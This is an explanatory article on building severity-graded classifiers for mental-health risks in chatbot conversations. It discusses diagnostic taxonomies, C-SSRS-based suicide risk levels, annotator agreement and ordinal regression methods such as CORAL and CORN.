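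The committee gives the example of a patient with prolonged grief disorder, PTSD and alcohol use disorder. A clinician would record all three diagnoses, rate the severity of each, and note anxiety separately as a shared feature. The current edition already has scales for symptoms that cut across disorders, but it puts them in a section that many readers treat as optional.

The reason for keeping categories is the one Sonuga-Barke gave, that clinicians have to choose from a limited set of actions. But the proposal would also let clinicians be less specific. A clinician who knows little about a patient could record only "psychosis" and change it to "schizophrenia" when the evidence allows. These are still plans, and the association has set no strict timetable for them, according to WBHM's *It’s the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*.

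### Whales, sharks and shared symptoms

*Folk Classification and Factor Rotations* (Haeffel, Jeronimus and colleagues, 2022) compares HiTOP to sorting animals by resemblance. This method would group whales with sharks and bats with birds because it ignores ancestry. Similarly, flu, glandular fever and Lyme disease can all cause fatigue, aches and headaches but need different treatments. Two people with the same disease, such as lupus, may also have quite different symptoms.

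Haeffel and colleagues also doubt that overlapping diagnoses are a flaw. About 60% of Americans over 65 have at least two chronic medical conditions, and nobody proposes merging heart disease and diabetes just because they often occur together. They argue that HiTOP mostly relabels the same symptoms, and that many people will still score high on several spectra. They conclude that HiTOP is not ready for clinics and may be biased against underrepresented groups. They recommend that clinicians stay with the DSM while researchers work on a system that accounts for causes.

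The HiTOP consortium's reply, *Answering Questions About the Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP)* (2022), calls many of the concerns unwarranted and describes how clinics already use the system, but accepts that some limitations are real. Use in clinics doesn't show that patients benefit, so that part of the reply is weak. A better answer is that the DSM also defines most disorders by their symptoms, so it has the same problem with whales and sharks.

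How much the objection matters depends on the decision. Causes are important for choosing a treatment, but they matter less when a chatbot has to decide whether to show a helpline, because a user who says they want to die should see it whatever the cause. A classifier used for that decision can sensibly group cases that have different causes but pose a similar risk.

### Comparing people is not the same as following one

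HiTOP's correlations come from comparing different people. They show that people who worry more tend to sleep worse, but not that Maya will sleep worse on nights when she worries more. The two relationships can even run in opposite directions. Fast typists usually make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, yet any typist who speeds up will make more mistakes.

Wardenaar and de Jonge (2013), in *Diagnostic heterogeneity in psychiatry*, argue that researchers should analyse differences between people, between symptoms and over time together. Repeated assessments alone do not achieve this. *Examining the role of personality functioning in a hierarchical taxonomy of psychopathology* used two years of repeated assessments but averaged the scores before building its hierarchy. The hierarchy therefore describes differences between people rather than changes over time.

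Despite this objection, HiTOP can describe which problems tend to occur in the same people. But a designer should not use it to predict how one user will change. If Maya's insomnia gets worse, the classifier should leave her suicidality score unchanged unless she gives some sign of suicidal thinking or the developer has evidence from following similar users that insomnia tends to lead to suicidality.

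### How gradual pressure can cause a sudden change

Another explanation for the correlations, offered by network models, is that symptoms cause each other. For example, worry keeps someone awake, lack of sleep makes it hard to concentrate, mistakes at work follow, and the mistakes cause more worry. On this view, there need be no underlying "depression" that causes all the symptoms.

A toy example shows how such a network can change suddenly. Suppose a person has five possible symptoms, and each is active whenever their stress level plus the number of other active symptoms is at least 6. As stress rises from 0 to 5, no symptoms appear. At 6, all five appear at once. Each symptom's total now includes 4 from the other symptoms, so all five persist until stress falls below 2. At a stress level of 4, the person could have no symptoms or all five, depending on whether stress had been rising from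 0 or falling from 6.

In this example, the cause varies by degree, but the person is either well or ill. If real symptoms behave like this, a low severity score could be accurate and still not show how close someone is to a sudden decline. If the links between symptoms were weaker, or each symptom had a different threshold, the symptoms could instead appear one at a time.

It is hard to tell from correlations whether symptoms share a cause or cause each other. *Distress as a bridge to suicidality in schizophrenia spectrum disorders* used network analysis to sort 30 symptoms into five clusters, including a distress cluster containing anxiety, guilt, tension and depression. The clusters closely matched the five dimensions that earlier researchers had found with factor analysis, so a designer can use the groupings without deciding which explanation is right. To detect sudden changes, though,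 researchers would have to follow the same people closely over time.

### What diagnoses are still good for

A diagnostic label can evidently help clinicians communicate even if it describes the patient badly. *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria* cites a survey in which 55% of clinicians found the DSM very or extremely useful for communicating diagnoses to colleagues, and 64% often or always used its codes for administration or billing. But the paper also argues that the DSM separates people's symptoms no better than random groupings would.

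Some diagnoses may also correspond to real diseases. In *Categories vs Dimensions* (Psychiatric Times, 2026), Ghaemi and Ruffalo object that HiTOP relies almost entirely on which symptoms occur together and neglects genetics, biological markers and the course of an illness. They regard schizophrenia and bipolar disorder as categorical diseases because both are highly heritable and share only about a third of their associated genes. They argue that partial overlap does not make two illnesses a single dimension.

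Ghaemi and Ruffalo are right about overlap, but high heritability doesn't make a condition a category. Height is also highly heritable, and they list it as a dimension. Current genetic risk scores for schizophrenia add up thousands of variants, and people in the top 10% of scores have only 2.3 times higher odds of the diagnosis. That looks more like many small influences than a single cause, although it doesn't rule out a threshold beyond which the illness begins.

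A classifier should not diagnose anyone, so it does not need to settle this. Its output must be useful to a human reviewer, and "possible psychosis, severe" is easier to act on than a high score for thought disorder. A classifier can use graded scales and still label them with familiar names.

### What a designer can borrow

This research is most useful as a source of candidate scales. It supports separate ratings for suicidality, low mood, anxiety, disordered eating and psychotic symptoms. It gives less guidance on mania and almost none on emotional dependence, so developers will have to design and test those scales mostly from scratch.

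A designer should also expect harms to occur together, so a training set in which hardly any text has more than one label is suspect. But a classifier should not try to match the correlations between diagnoses. Most of the samples that Ringwald and colleagues pooled recorded lifetime diagnoses, so a person who had PTSD at 20 and depression at 40 counted as having both, even though the two may never appear in the same conversation. A model also should not infer one harm from another. Most messages that express depression contain no suicidal thoughts and should be scored as containing none.

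When a message is vague, a classifier could stay at a broad level of the hierarchy, which is better than forcing a specific label the message doesn't support. The DSM committee's plan for clinicians who know little about a patient is similar. If Maya writes only that everything feels pointless, the classifier could report distress without naming a narrower problem. If she adds that she keeps thinking about dying, it could also report suicidality.

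Population norms are harder to apply to a classifier. On many psychological tests, a score one standard deviation above average puts a person in roughly the top 16% of the general population. Users of a mental-health app are probably more distressed than that population. If their average were one standard deviation higher, the same score would be typical among them. A developer therefore has to choose a comparison group before describing a user as "unusually distressed".

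### Estimating symptom scores from language

Questionnaire scores don't transfer directly either, because a chat contains only what the user happened to mention. A model could still try to estimate a user's score on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire from the conversation. A developer could test these estimates by asking consenting users to complete the questionnaire and comparing their scores with the model's estimates.

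The usual measure of success is correlation, which can be respectable even when the errors for individuals are large. Suppose PHQ-9 scores in a group have a standard deviation of 6 points, and the model's estimates have a correlation of .6 with them. The typical error is then 6 × √(1 − .6²), or 4.8 points, compared with 6 points if everyone were given the group's average score. Such a model could help compare the average distress of two large groups, but it would often put individual users on the wrong side of the customary threshold of 10.

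An estimate can also look accurate because it measures something related. Suppose a model's "anxiety" score actually measures depression and correlates at .7 with a depression questionnaire. If depression and anxiety correlate at .47, the score will correlate at about .33 with anxiety (.7 × .47), even though it contains no information specific to anxiety. Developers should therefore compare each score with questionnaires for related problems as well as the one for the problem it is meant to measure.

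Many systems are described as dimensional without meeting a strict standard for the term. Psychiatry at the Margins sets out three meanings of "dimension" from work by Hopwood and colleagues. In the loosest sense, any continuous score qualifies, including a classifier's rating from 0 to 100. A stricter sense requires the score's indicators to vary together as one quantity, and the strictest also requires that quantity to be distinguishable from related ones. If a classifier's scores for anxiety and low mood can't be distinguished from each other, the developer would do better to merge them into a single rating of distress. Suicidality should keep its own scale even if it correlates strongly with distress, because it calls for a different response.

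## Writing a severity scale and collecting ratings

Annotators have to decide for themselves what words such as "moderate" and "severe" mean if the scale doesn't define them. One may call a message moderate because the writer sounds desperate, while another calls it low because the writer mentions no plan. *PsyGUARD* (2024), which describes a system for detecting suicide risk in counselling, suggests that a common scale of no, low, moderate or severe risk may be more subjective than the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS). The C-SSRS defines each level by particular facts.

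### How the C-SSRS defines its levels

In the screening version of the Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008), an interviewer asks up to six yes-or-no questions. The first five are about thoughts:

| Level | What the person reports |
|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead | Wishing to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up |
| 2. Suicidal thoughts | Thoughts of killing themselves, but no method, intent or plan |
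| 3. Thoughts with a method | Having considered how, but with no specific plan or intent to act |
| 4. Intent | Some intention of acting, but no specific plan |
| 5. Intent with a plan | At least some details worked out, and an intention to carry them out |

The sixth question is about behaviour, such as giving away valuables, writing a suicide note or making an attempt. Anyone who answers no to the second question goes straight to the sixth, so a person who denies suicidal thoughts still has to answer it.

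The yes-or-no answers determine the level, so the interviewer never has to judge how severe the thoughts are overall. Level 4 differs from level 3 in that the person has some intention of acting. The full interview also separates thoughts from behaviour, with a graded scale for thoughts and a list of types for behaviour.

Annotators can look for the same facts in a post, although they can't ask follow-up questions. Psychologists and trained C-SSRS assessors did this for *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2025), labelling 1,200 posts on a scale from 0 to 6.

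### The same names with different rules

Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization of Time-variant and Time-invariant Assessment of Suicidality on Reddit*, explain why they changed the scale for social media. Some people on a suicide forum describe their own past struggles to encourage others, and a literal reading of the C-SSRS would class them as having suicidal thoughts. The researchers added a "Supportive" category for them, and an "Indicator" category for people who mention risk factors, such as a divorce or a bereavement, without expressing a wish to harm themselves.

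Several later datasets dropped "Supportive" and kept four levels: Indicator, Ideation, Behavior and Attempt. Krishnan and colleagues used them for their Reddit benchmark. So did Li and Zhao (2025), in *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset*, and Zheng, Tao and Zhou (2025), in *RSD-15K*, a collection of 14,613 labelled posts. But each team wrote its own definitions. Here is how three invented messages would come out:

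| Message | Krishnan and colleagues | Li and Zhao | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm a burden to everyone and nothing will ever get better." | Ideation | Indicator | No clear fit |
| "I've written my suicide note." | Attempt | Behavior | Behavior |
| "I tried to kill myself at 19. I'm so glad I'm still here." | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt |

Krishnan and colleagues count hopelessness and feeling like a burden as Ideation, while Li and Zhao require an explicit suicidal statement. Zheng and colleagues use Indicator only for posts with no suicidal risk and Ideation only for posts with suicidal thoughts, so the first message falls between the two. A developer who pooled these datasets because the label names match would train a classifier on contradictory labels.

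### Old attempts and present danger

The third message gets the top level under all three sets of rules, although the writer seems to be well. Zheng and colleagues tell annotators to use Attempt for any past attempt, whether or not the writer has suicidal thoughts now. *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* (2025) also defines the level by the writer's history.

That does damage mainly because Krishnan and colleagues link each level to a response, so the top level means more than "has attempted suicide". For Indicator, they recommend making resources available, and for Ideation, direct engagement, a safety plan and follow-up. For Behavior, they recommend a prompt evaluation and limiting access to means. They treat Attempt as a psychiatric emergency but define it to include both past and imminent attempts, so someone who recovered years ago is in the same class as someone in immediate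 danger.

Mixing the two also makes it hard to tell whether people are getting worse. Li and Zhao collected three successive posts for each of 500 cases. Two annotators labelled the latest post alone, then labelled it again after reading the two earlier posts and their comments. The added history raised the label in 171 cases and never lowered it. The share of cases labelled Attempt rose from 7.2% for the first post alone to 17.6% for all three.

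Li and Zhao conclude that single posts understate risk and that the users' risk may have escalated. The conclusion about single posts is reasonable, but the evidence for escalation is weak. Their rules label a case Attempt if any post mentions a past attempt, and at least Behavior if any post mentions past self-harm. Reading more posts can reveal these past events but can't undo them, so the labels would tend to rise even if nobody's condition had changed. Comparing the first and last posts, each labelled on its own, would be a fairer test of escalation.

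The simplest remedy is to record attempts separately, as described earlier, and note how long ago each one was. Annotators also need a way to record doubt. *Before the Labels* (2026) examines ScAN, a dataset of 12,759 hospital notes with separate labels for attempts and suicidal thoughts. The attempt labels include "unsure" as well as positive and negative. The paper cautions that labels on clinical notes measure documented evidence, not suicidality itself. Labels on chats have a similar limit.

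### Drafting levels for a new harm

For emotional dependence on a chatbot there is no equivalent of the C-SSRS to adapt. A developer could start by choosing one thing that should increase from level to level, such as how much the user has given up for the chatbot, and then look for signs of it that an annotator could point to in the text:

| Level | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No sign of attachment | "Can you check my essay?" |
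| 1 | Prefers the chatbot to people, but mentions no cost | "You're easier to talk to than my friends." |
| 2 | Has given up something for it, such as sleep, work or time with others | "I skipped my sister's birthday to talk to you." |
| 3 | Has given up most other contact, or can't cope without it | "I've stopped seeing everyone. You're all I need." |

The line between levels 1 and 2 is whether the conversation states a harmful effect, which two annotators can both check. The developer would then have them independently label perhaps 100 conversations, and would rewrite the criteria wherever they often disagree.

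Level 3 in this draft may have the same flaw as Attempt, since someone could feel unable to cope without a chatbot and still see friends every day. If many such users appear in the trial, the developer should rate coping and contact with friends separately.

### Yes or no, levels, scores or comparisons

Annotators don't have to use levels at all. These are the main options:

| Format | What the annotator does | Cost | Main weakness |
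|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Decides whether the harm is present | Lowest | Hides differences in severity |
| Three to five levels | Matches the text to written criteria | Training on the criteria | Disputes at the boundaries |
| 0–100 rating | Picks a number | Quick, but hard to standardise | One person's 60 may be another's 75 |
| Best–worst comparison | Picks the most and least severe of four texts | Repeated reading | Gives only a relative ranking |

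Few people could explain why a message deserves 62 and not 65 on a scale from 0 to 100, even though such a scale looks the most precise. Many annotators stick to round numbers, so in practice the scale has far fewer than 101 steps. Written descriptions at 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 would help, but they would also make it close to a five-level scale.

Asking annotators to compare messages avoids the problem of people using numbers differently. Comparing every pair is rarely practical, because 1,000 messages make 499,500 pairs. Best–worst comparison is more efficient. If an annotator picks A as the most severe of four messages and D as the least, those two picks settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only B against C. A message's score is its number of most-severe picks minus its number of least-severe picks, all divided by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared eight times,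 with five picks as most severe and one as least, would score 0.5.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, found that best-worst scaling gave more consistent results than a nine-point scale for the same number of annotations. They studied how positive or negative words and phrases were, so the advantage may not carry over to long and distressing conversations. With 2,000 sets of four, annotators would read each of 1,000 messages eight times. The method also ranks messages only against each other, so the worst message in a harmless batch still comes out on top. A developer could fix this by mixing in messages whose severity experts have already agreed on.

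All of these formats require people to read upsetting material. For *SuiChat-CN* (2026), a dataset of Chinese group chats, annotators had psychological consultations before and after the work and regular conversations during it. Zheng and colleagues gave each annotator 500 posts a day, which is less than a minute per post over eight hours. They saw the daily plan as a way to reduce errors, but annotators probably could not weigh a long post carefully at that speed.

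### What cutting a scale loses

Suppose that severity follows a bell curve and has a correlation of .50 with some outcome, such as later distress. If a developer reduces severity to yes or no, the new correlation is

r(cut) = r × φ(c) / √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of people above the cut, c is the position of the cut in standard deviations from the average, and φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. For a cut at the median, φ(c) is 0.399 and the square root is 0.5, so the correlation falls to .50 × 0.80, or .40. For a cut at the top 10%, the figures are 0.175 and 0.3, and the correlation falls to .29.

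The same assumptions give results for scales with more levels:

| How the developer records severity | Correlation with the outcome |
|---|---|
| Exact value | .50 |
| Five equal groups | .47 |
| Four equal groups | .46 |
| Three equal groups | .45 |
| Yes or no, cut at the median | .40 |
| Yes or no, cut at the top 10% | .29 |
| Yes or no, cut at the top 1% | .13 |

Most of the loss comes from reducing the scale to two groups, especially when one is small. Four levels keep nearly all the information, even if posts are spread unevenly across them. In Zheng and colleagues' data, 49% of posts are at Ideation and under 6% at Attempt, and with those proportions the correlation would still be .45.

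Studies of real measures also favour finer scales. Markon, Chmielewski and Miller (2011), in *The Reliability and Validity of Discrete and Continuous Measures of Psychopathology*, combined 58 studies with 59,575 participants. They estimated that continuous measures were 15% more reliable than discrete ones and 37% more valid, where validity is how strongly a measure correlates with other things it ought to be related to. By the formula above, undoing a cut at the top quarter should raise a correlation by about 36%.

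These results are a strong reason not to collect only yes-or-no labels, but a weak reason to use a 0–100 rating. The correlations in the table apply only if people rate severity without error. Random error multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability, the share of the variation in ratings that isn't error. If 0–100 ratings had a reliability of .60, their correlation of .50 would fall to .39, slightly below the .41 for four equal levels with a reliability of .80. So a developer should add levels only if annotators can tell them apart.

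### How well annotators agree

Two annotators who guess at random will sometimes agree, so researchers usually report a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people agree on 80% of messages and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is .30 / .50, or .60. Krippendorff's alpha, another common statistic, has the same range and a similar meaning. These are some results for suicide risk:

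| Source | Scale | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Detection of Suicidal Risk on Social Media* | Four levels | κ = .56 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Four levels | κ = .72 |
| Li and Zhao | Four levels, single posts | κ = .80 |
| *Evaluating Reasoning LLMs for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* | Seven levels | κ = .82 |
| Krishnan and colleagues | Four levels, 20 posts | Weighted κ = .94 to .96 |

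The seven-level scale produced better agreement than most of the four-level ones, so the number of levels alone doesn't determine how well raters agree. The highest agreement figures use a weighted kappa, which hardly penalises a difference of one level. They also cover only 20 posts, because a single psychiatrist labelled the other 496.

Training can also raise agreement. Zheng and colleagues had annotators practise on 100 posts until they matched the experts' labels on 95% of them. During the main work, annotators left uncertain cases blank for a joint decision with supervisors. If those cases were missing from the agreement test, the result of .72 overstates how well people agreed on ordinary posts. Krishnan and colleagues gave their two additional psychiatrists no training, to test whether the written rules were clear enough on their own. A developer needs to test agreement both with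 and without training, since new annotators will eventually have to learn the scale from the rules.

Replacing people with language models doesn't remove disagreement. *SuiChat-CN* took its labels from a consensus among 17 models, whose kappa was only .42.

### Rating a user and rating a reply

A user's severity and the quality of a chatbot's reply need separate scales, and clinicians seem to disagree about them in different ways.

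Even a yes-or-no question can be hard to answer consistently. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable or undesirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. These raw percentages include chance agreement, so they show weaker agreement than a kappa of .71 to .77 would. If the clinicians called half the replies desirable, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa would be between .42 and .54. If they called 80% desirable, kappa would be only .09 to .28.

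VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, shows how much agreement between raters can change. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes the first round, in which 15 clinicians with little training rated simulated conversations. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 57% of the ratings, even after the researchers merged two of the five options.

The team then revised the rubric and trained the raters properly. Bentley, Belli and colleagues report an alpha of .77 for the new round in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*. Three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour and were unanimous on 74.7% of the judgements. The ratings differed 17% of the time when compared in pairs, the method used in the first round. The study can't separate the effect of the new rubric from that of the training. The second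 group was also smaller, and all six raters worked for the company that developed the test.

The scale runs from "best practice" through "suboptimal but low potential for harm" to "high potential for harm", and the most common remaining disagreement was between the two ends. This happened because one serious failure is enough for the worst rating, so two clinicians who disagree only about whether the chatbot asked clearly about suicidal thoughts can give opposite ratings. A developer who rates replies should therefore keep the answer to each item, such as whether the chatbot asked about safety or offered a crisis line, as well as the overall grade.

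The same clinicians rated each simulated user's risk as none, low, high or imminent. Their ratings matched the level in the user's script 71.6% of the time, and 55 of the 59 mismatches were off by one level. These figures compare the clinicians with the script, not with each other, and the model playing the user may not have conveyed the intended risk. Still, the doctoral trainees in the study by Lyu and colleagues also mostly differed by one level when they graded severity. Disagreements about severity seem to be largely about where one level ends and the next begins, as one would expect if severity varies by degree.

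### When to keep the disagreement

Suppose five annotators rate two messages on a scale from 1 to 4, where 4 means an emergency. The first message gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and the second gets 2, 2, 2, 4 and 4. A majority vote labels both as 2, which hides that two people thought the second was an emergency. Averaging gives the second message 2.8, which is close to 3, a rating nobody gave it. Storing all five ratings avoids both problems, and a developer can use the spread in training.

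Whether the spread of ratings is worth keeping depends on why annotators disagree. If an annotator overlooked a stated date or misread a rule, the developer should correct the label. But some messages can be read in two ways. Li and Zhao describe a post whose author regrets not having foreseen that "this day" would come. The phrase could refer to a suicide or to some other misfortune, and annotators can't settle which by discussing it. Annotators may also agree on what a message means but disagree about how serious it is. In both cases the spread is worth keeping, because a single label would imply more certainty than the text supports.

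The spread doesn't measure severity, however. If half the annotators think a message is a joke and half think it is an emergency, it almost certainly doesn't belong in the middle of the scale.

Some researchers remove the difficult cases instead. Gaur and colleagues left out all 52 users labelled Indicator, about a tenth of their sample, because the four psychiatrists disagreed so much about those users' posts. Agreement on individual posts was .76 for the remaining 448 users. Removing the Indicator users made the data cleaner, but a classifier trained on the remaining data would have no examples of people who show risk factors without saying that they are suicidal, and many such people will use chatbots.

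The spread of ratings is worth keeping only if there are enough annotators. With three, a two-to-one split may only mean that one person was tired. A developer with a limited budget could have two people rate every message and add three more raters when the first two ratings are more than one level apart or would lead to different responses. A random sample of the other messages should also get five ratings, because two people can agree by chance on a message that would divide a larger group.

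## Training a model to give graded output

Once annotators have graded enough messages, a developer can train a model to grade new ones. The score from an existing yes/no detector is a poor substitute for this training because, like the scores from OpenAI's moderation service, it measures confidence, and yes/no training does little to make it reflect severity.

### Why confidence is not severity

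Suppose a detector learns from messages that annotators have marked "suicidal" or "not suicidal". Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the labels. The usual loss for yes/no labels is cross-entropy. For a message marked "suicidal", it equals −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to "suicidal". The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.01 at p = 0.99.

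"I sometimes wish I wouldn't wake up" and "I've chosen the day to kill myself" are both labelled "suicidal", so training pushes both scores towards 1. The detector can then give the passive wish the same score as the active plan.

Scores may still rise somewhat with severity, because mild cases are often ambiguous. If only 60% of annotators would mark a passive wish to die as suicidal, a well-trained detector gives it about 0.6. But scores stop tracking severity when someone states a mild wish clearly or only hints at a plan. "It's all arranged now" could get a low score even if the writer is in serious danger.

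Even a service that returns both probability and severity scores may not let developers use both. By default, Google's API uses both to filter Gemini's replies, but the settings page in its web console lets developers set thresholds only for probability.

A model needs graded labels to learn severity. The examples below use four levels of suicide risk:

- **Level 0:** no suicidal thoughts
- **Level 1:** a wish to be dead
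- **Level 2:** thoughts of killing oneself
- **Level 3:** a plan or an intention to act

### Classes without an order

The simplest graded model is an ordinary classifier with a softmax, which gives each level a probability. If y is the level the annotators chose, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p(y)

Suppose a message belongs at level 3 and two models both give that level a probability of 0.2. One puts 0.7 on level 2 and the other puts 0.7 on level 0. Both have a cross-entropy loss of 1.61, though the second model's error is far worse. *DOSE* (2026), a paper on grading medical images, makes the same criticism of cross-entropy. Mistaking mild disease for moderate rarely changes the treatment, but mistaking mild for severe often does.

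A classifier can still learn the order of the levels from the messages, because messages at neighbouring levels tend to be worded similarly. Krishnan and colleagues tested prompted models that had no special ordinal training for the task, and the best of them came within one level of the psychiatrist's rating about 90% of the time.

A developer can also encode the order of the levels in the training labels. *AttentionDep* (2025), which grades depression in online posts, spreads each label over several levels, with less weight on levels further from the labelled one. For a message at level 2, the targets for levels 0 to 3 might be 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20. If q(j) is the target for level j, the loss becomes −Σ q(j) log p(j), and a model that puts its remaining probability on a neighbouring level gets a lower loss than one that puts it on a distant level.

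### A single number

Regression treats the level as a quantity. The model returns one score, s, and the usual loss is the squared error:

L = (y − s)²

The formula gives errors of one, two and three levels penalties of 1, 4 and 9, so it accounts for the order of the levels. But it also assumes that the levels are equally spaced. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object to this assumption in *SIGMA* for the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire with the answers "not at all", "several days", "more than half the days" and "nearly every day". If those answers mean about 0, 3, 9 and 13 days in two weeks, the middle step is twice as large as the first.

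Regression also handles ambiguity badly. If a message is equally likely to be a joke at level 0 or a plan at level 3, a score of 1.5 minimizes the expected squared error.

### Asking "above this level?"

Ordinal regression replaces the question "Which level?" with K − 1 yes/no questions, where K is the number of levels. Our scale has four levels, so the three questions are whether the message is above level 0, above level 1 and above level 2.

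CORAL (short for "consistent rank logits") is a popular version for neural networks. Cao, Mirjalili and Raschka (2019), in *Rank consistent ordinal regression for neural networks with application to age estimation*, calculate each probability as

P(y > k) = σ(g(x) + b(k))

Here σ is the sigmoid, g(x) is a single number that the network computes from the message, and b(k) is a constant, or bias, for each question. The loss adds up the cross-entropy of all the questions:

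L = −Σ [t(k) log P(y > k) + (1 − t(k)) log(1 − P(y > k))]

where t(k) is 1 if the true level is above k and 0 otherwise. If a message belongs at level 3, a model that places it at level 2 gets one question wrong, and a model that places it at level 0 gets all three wrong.

Earlier networks gave each question its own weights, so the answers could contradict each other. A model might assign a probability of 0.5 to being above level 1 and 0.6 to being above level 2, which would give level 2 itself a probability of −0.1. In CORAL, the questions share the same weights, and therefore the same g(x), and differ only in their biases.

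Cao and colleagues prove that the biases are in the right order when the loss is at its minimum. Every message above level 2 is also above level 1, so the lower question has at least as many "yes" labels. If b(2) were larger than b(1), changing one to match the other would reduce the loss.

With biases of 2.20, 0.85 and −1.39, for example, a message with g(x) = 0 gets probabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.20. A more worrying message with g(x) = 1 gets 0.96, 0.86 and 0.40. All three probabilities rise with g(x) and stay in the same order.

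The researchers tested CORAL by estimating people's ages from photographs. On one dataset, the average error fell from 3.34 years with a plain classifier to 2.64 with CORAL. On two others, it fell from 3.60 to 3.47 and from 5.65 to 5.25. But age has dozens of levels, and the boundaries between them aren't disputed, so CORAL may help less with a four-level suicide scale.

To keep its output consistent, CORAL has to use one number for every step. The same quantity must move a message from "no thoughts" to "a wish to be dead" and from thoughts to a plan. This fits poorly with the evidence that suicidal desire and planning can change separately.

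*Deep Neural Networks for Rank-Consistent Ordinal Regression Based On Conditional Probabilities* (2021) introduces an alternative called CORN, which removes the shared weights. CORN estimates the probability that a message is above level 0, then the probability that it is above level 1 given that it is above level 0, and so on. Multiplying these gives the overall probability of exceeding each level, which cannot rise from one level to the next because no factor exceeds 1. However, each later estimate has fewer training examples, and the last uses only messages at levels 2 and 3, which may be scarce.

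### What a class or an average hides

Suppose an ordinal model puts the chances of a message being above levels 0, 1 and 2 at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2. Subtracting neighbouring values gives the probability of each level:

- Level 0: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1
- Level 1: 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2
- Level 2: 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5
- Level 3: 0.2

The expected level is (0 × 0.1) + (1 × 0.2) + (2 × 0.5) + (3 × 0.2), or 1.8. Here is that message (A) beside two others with the same average:

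| Message | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Most likely level | Expected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 1.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.8 |

A system that keeps only the most likely level treats A and B alike, although A has a one-in-five chance of involving a plan and B has none. A system that keeps only the average treats A, B and C alike, although C might be "Tonight's the night" from someone who is either going on a date or planning to die. Averaging also assumes that the steps between levels are equal, even if the model was trained without that assumption.

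The choice of model limits which of these answers are possible. CORAL cannot produce C with the biases above. If it gives level 3 a probability of 0.6, it must give the levels above 0 a combined probability of 0.98, which leaves only 0.02 for the innocent reading. A plain classifier or CORN can represent C. So if many messages are either harmless or very serious, a plain classifier may describe them better than CORAL, even though it ignores the order of the levels.

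Small differences in score deserve little weight. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) describes a safety model with five ordered risk levels, whose scores overlapped mostly between neighbouring levels. The scores agreed well with people's judgements of which of two items was worse only when the scores were far apart. The difference between expected levels of 1.9 and 1.8 is therefore no good reason to put one user ahead of another.

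### A separate grade for each harm

A classifier that grades several harms needs a severity output for each, and the CORAL formula extends easily to this case. For each harm h, the model computes its own number and uses its own biases:

P(y(h) > k) = σ(g(h, x) + b(h, k))

The total loss is the sum of the losses for each harm that the annotators rated.

Microsoft's older moderation service made a yes/no decision for each type of content, according to the company's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, whereas its Azure filter gives separate grades. The newer service may or may not use an ordinal loss. Microsoft says only that its filters use multiclass classification, which can also mean a plain classifier for each harm.

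*BingoGuard* (2025) trains a language model to write out a harm topic and, as a separate task, a level from 0 to 4. Self-harm is one of the topics, but only 89 test examples concern it. That is an average of about 22 for each of the four harmful levels, too few to check the grades reliably.

Tang and colleagues go a step further and link the outputs. Their model, SIGMA, estimates the eight PHQ-8 answers from recorded interviews. It computes one overall severity, θ, and gives each symptom i its own curve:

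P(answer to i is at least k) = σ(a(i) × (θ − b(i, k)))

The thresholds b(i, k) show how severe the depression must be before each answer becomes likely, and the model learns their spacing from the data. The factor a(i) shows how sharply the symptom responds to severity. Feelings of failure responded most sharply. Tiredness had the lowest first threshold, at −1.03, so it appeared even in mild depression, but it was a poor guide to severity.

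Sharing one θ makes sense for symptoms of a single condition, but it would be a mistake for a list that includes suicide, eating disorders and dependence on a chatbot, because it would link harms that often occur separately.

### A model with two heads

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa*, try to combine the benefits of categories and order. They start from MentalRoBERTa, a language model trained on Reddit posts about mental health. Their model takes five consecutive posts by one user and predicts the risk level of the sixth, from Indicator to Attempt. It has two output layers, or heads, one using CORAL and the other a plain classifier, and averages their probabilities.

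The training loss combines three parts:

L = 0.5 × L(CORAL) + 0.3 × L(cross-entropy) + 0.2 × L(focal)

Focal loss multiplies the usual loss, −log p, by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the model gives the correct level. Here the loss is also multiplied by a weight that is larger for rarer levels. The factor (1 − p)² is 0.01 when p is 0.9 and 0.81 when p is 0.1, so training concentrates on examples where p is low.

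The original data contained 7,383 samples, of which only 348 were at the Attempt level. The model reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each level) of 0.354. The researchers then used a language model to paraphrase the Attempt samples. They also added 3,722 new sequences from a suicide forum and had several language models label them by vote. Macro F1 rose to 0.510, and quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises each error by the square of its distance from the correct level, rose from 0.241 to 0.469.

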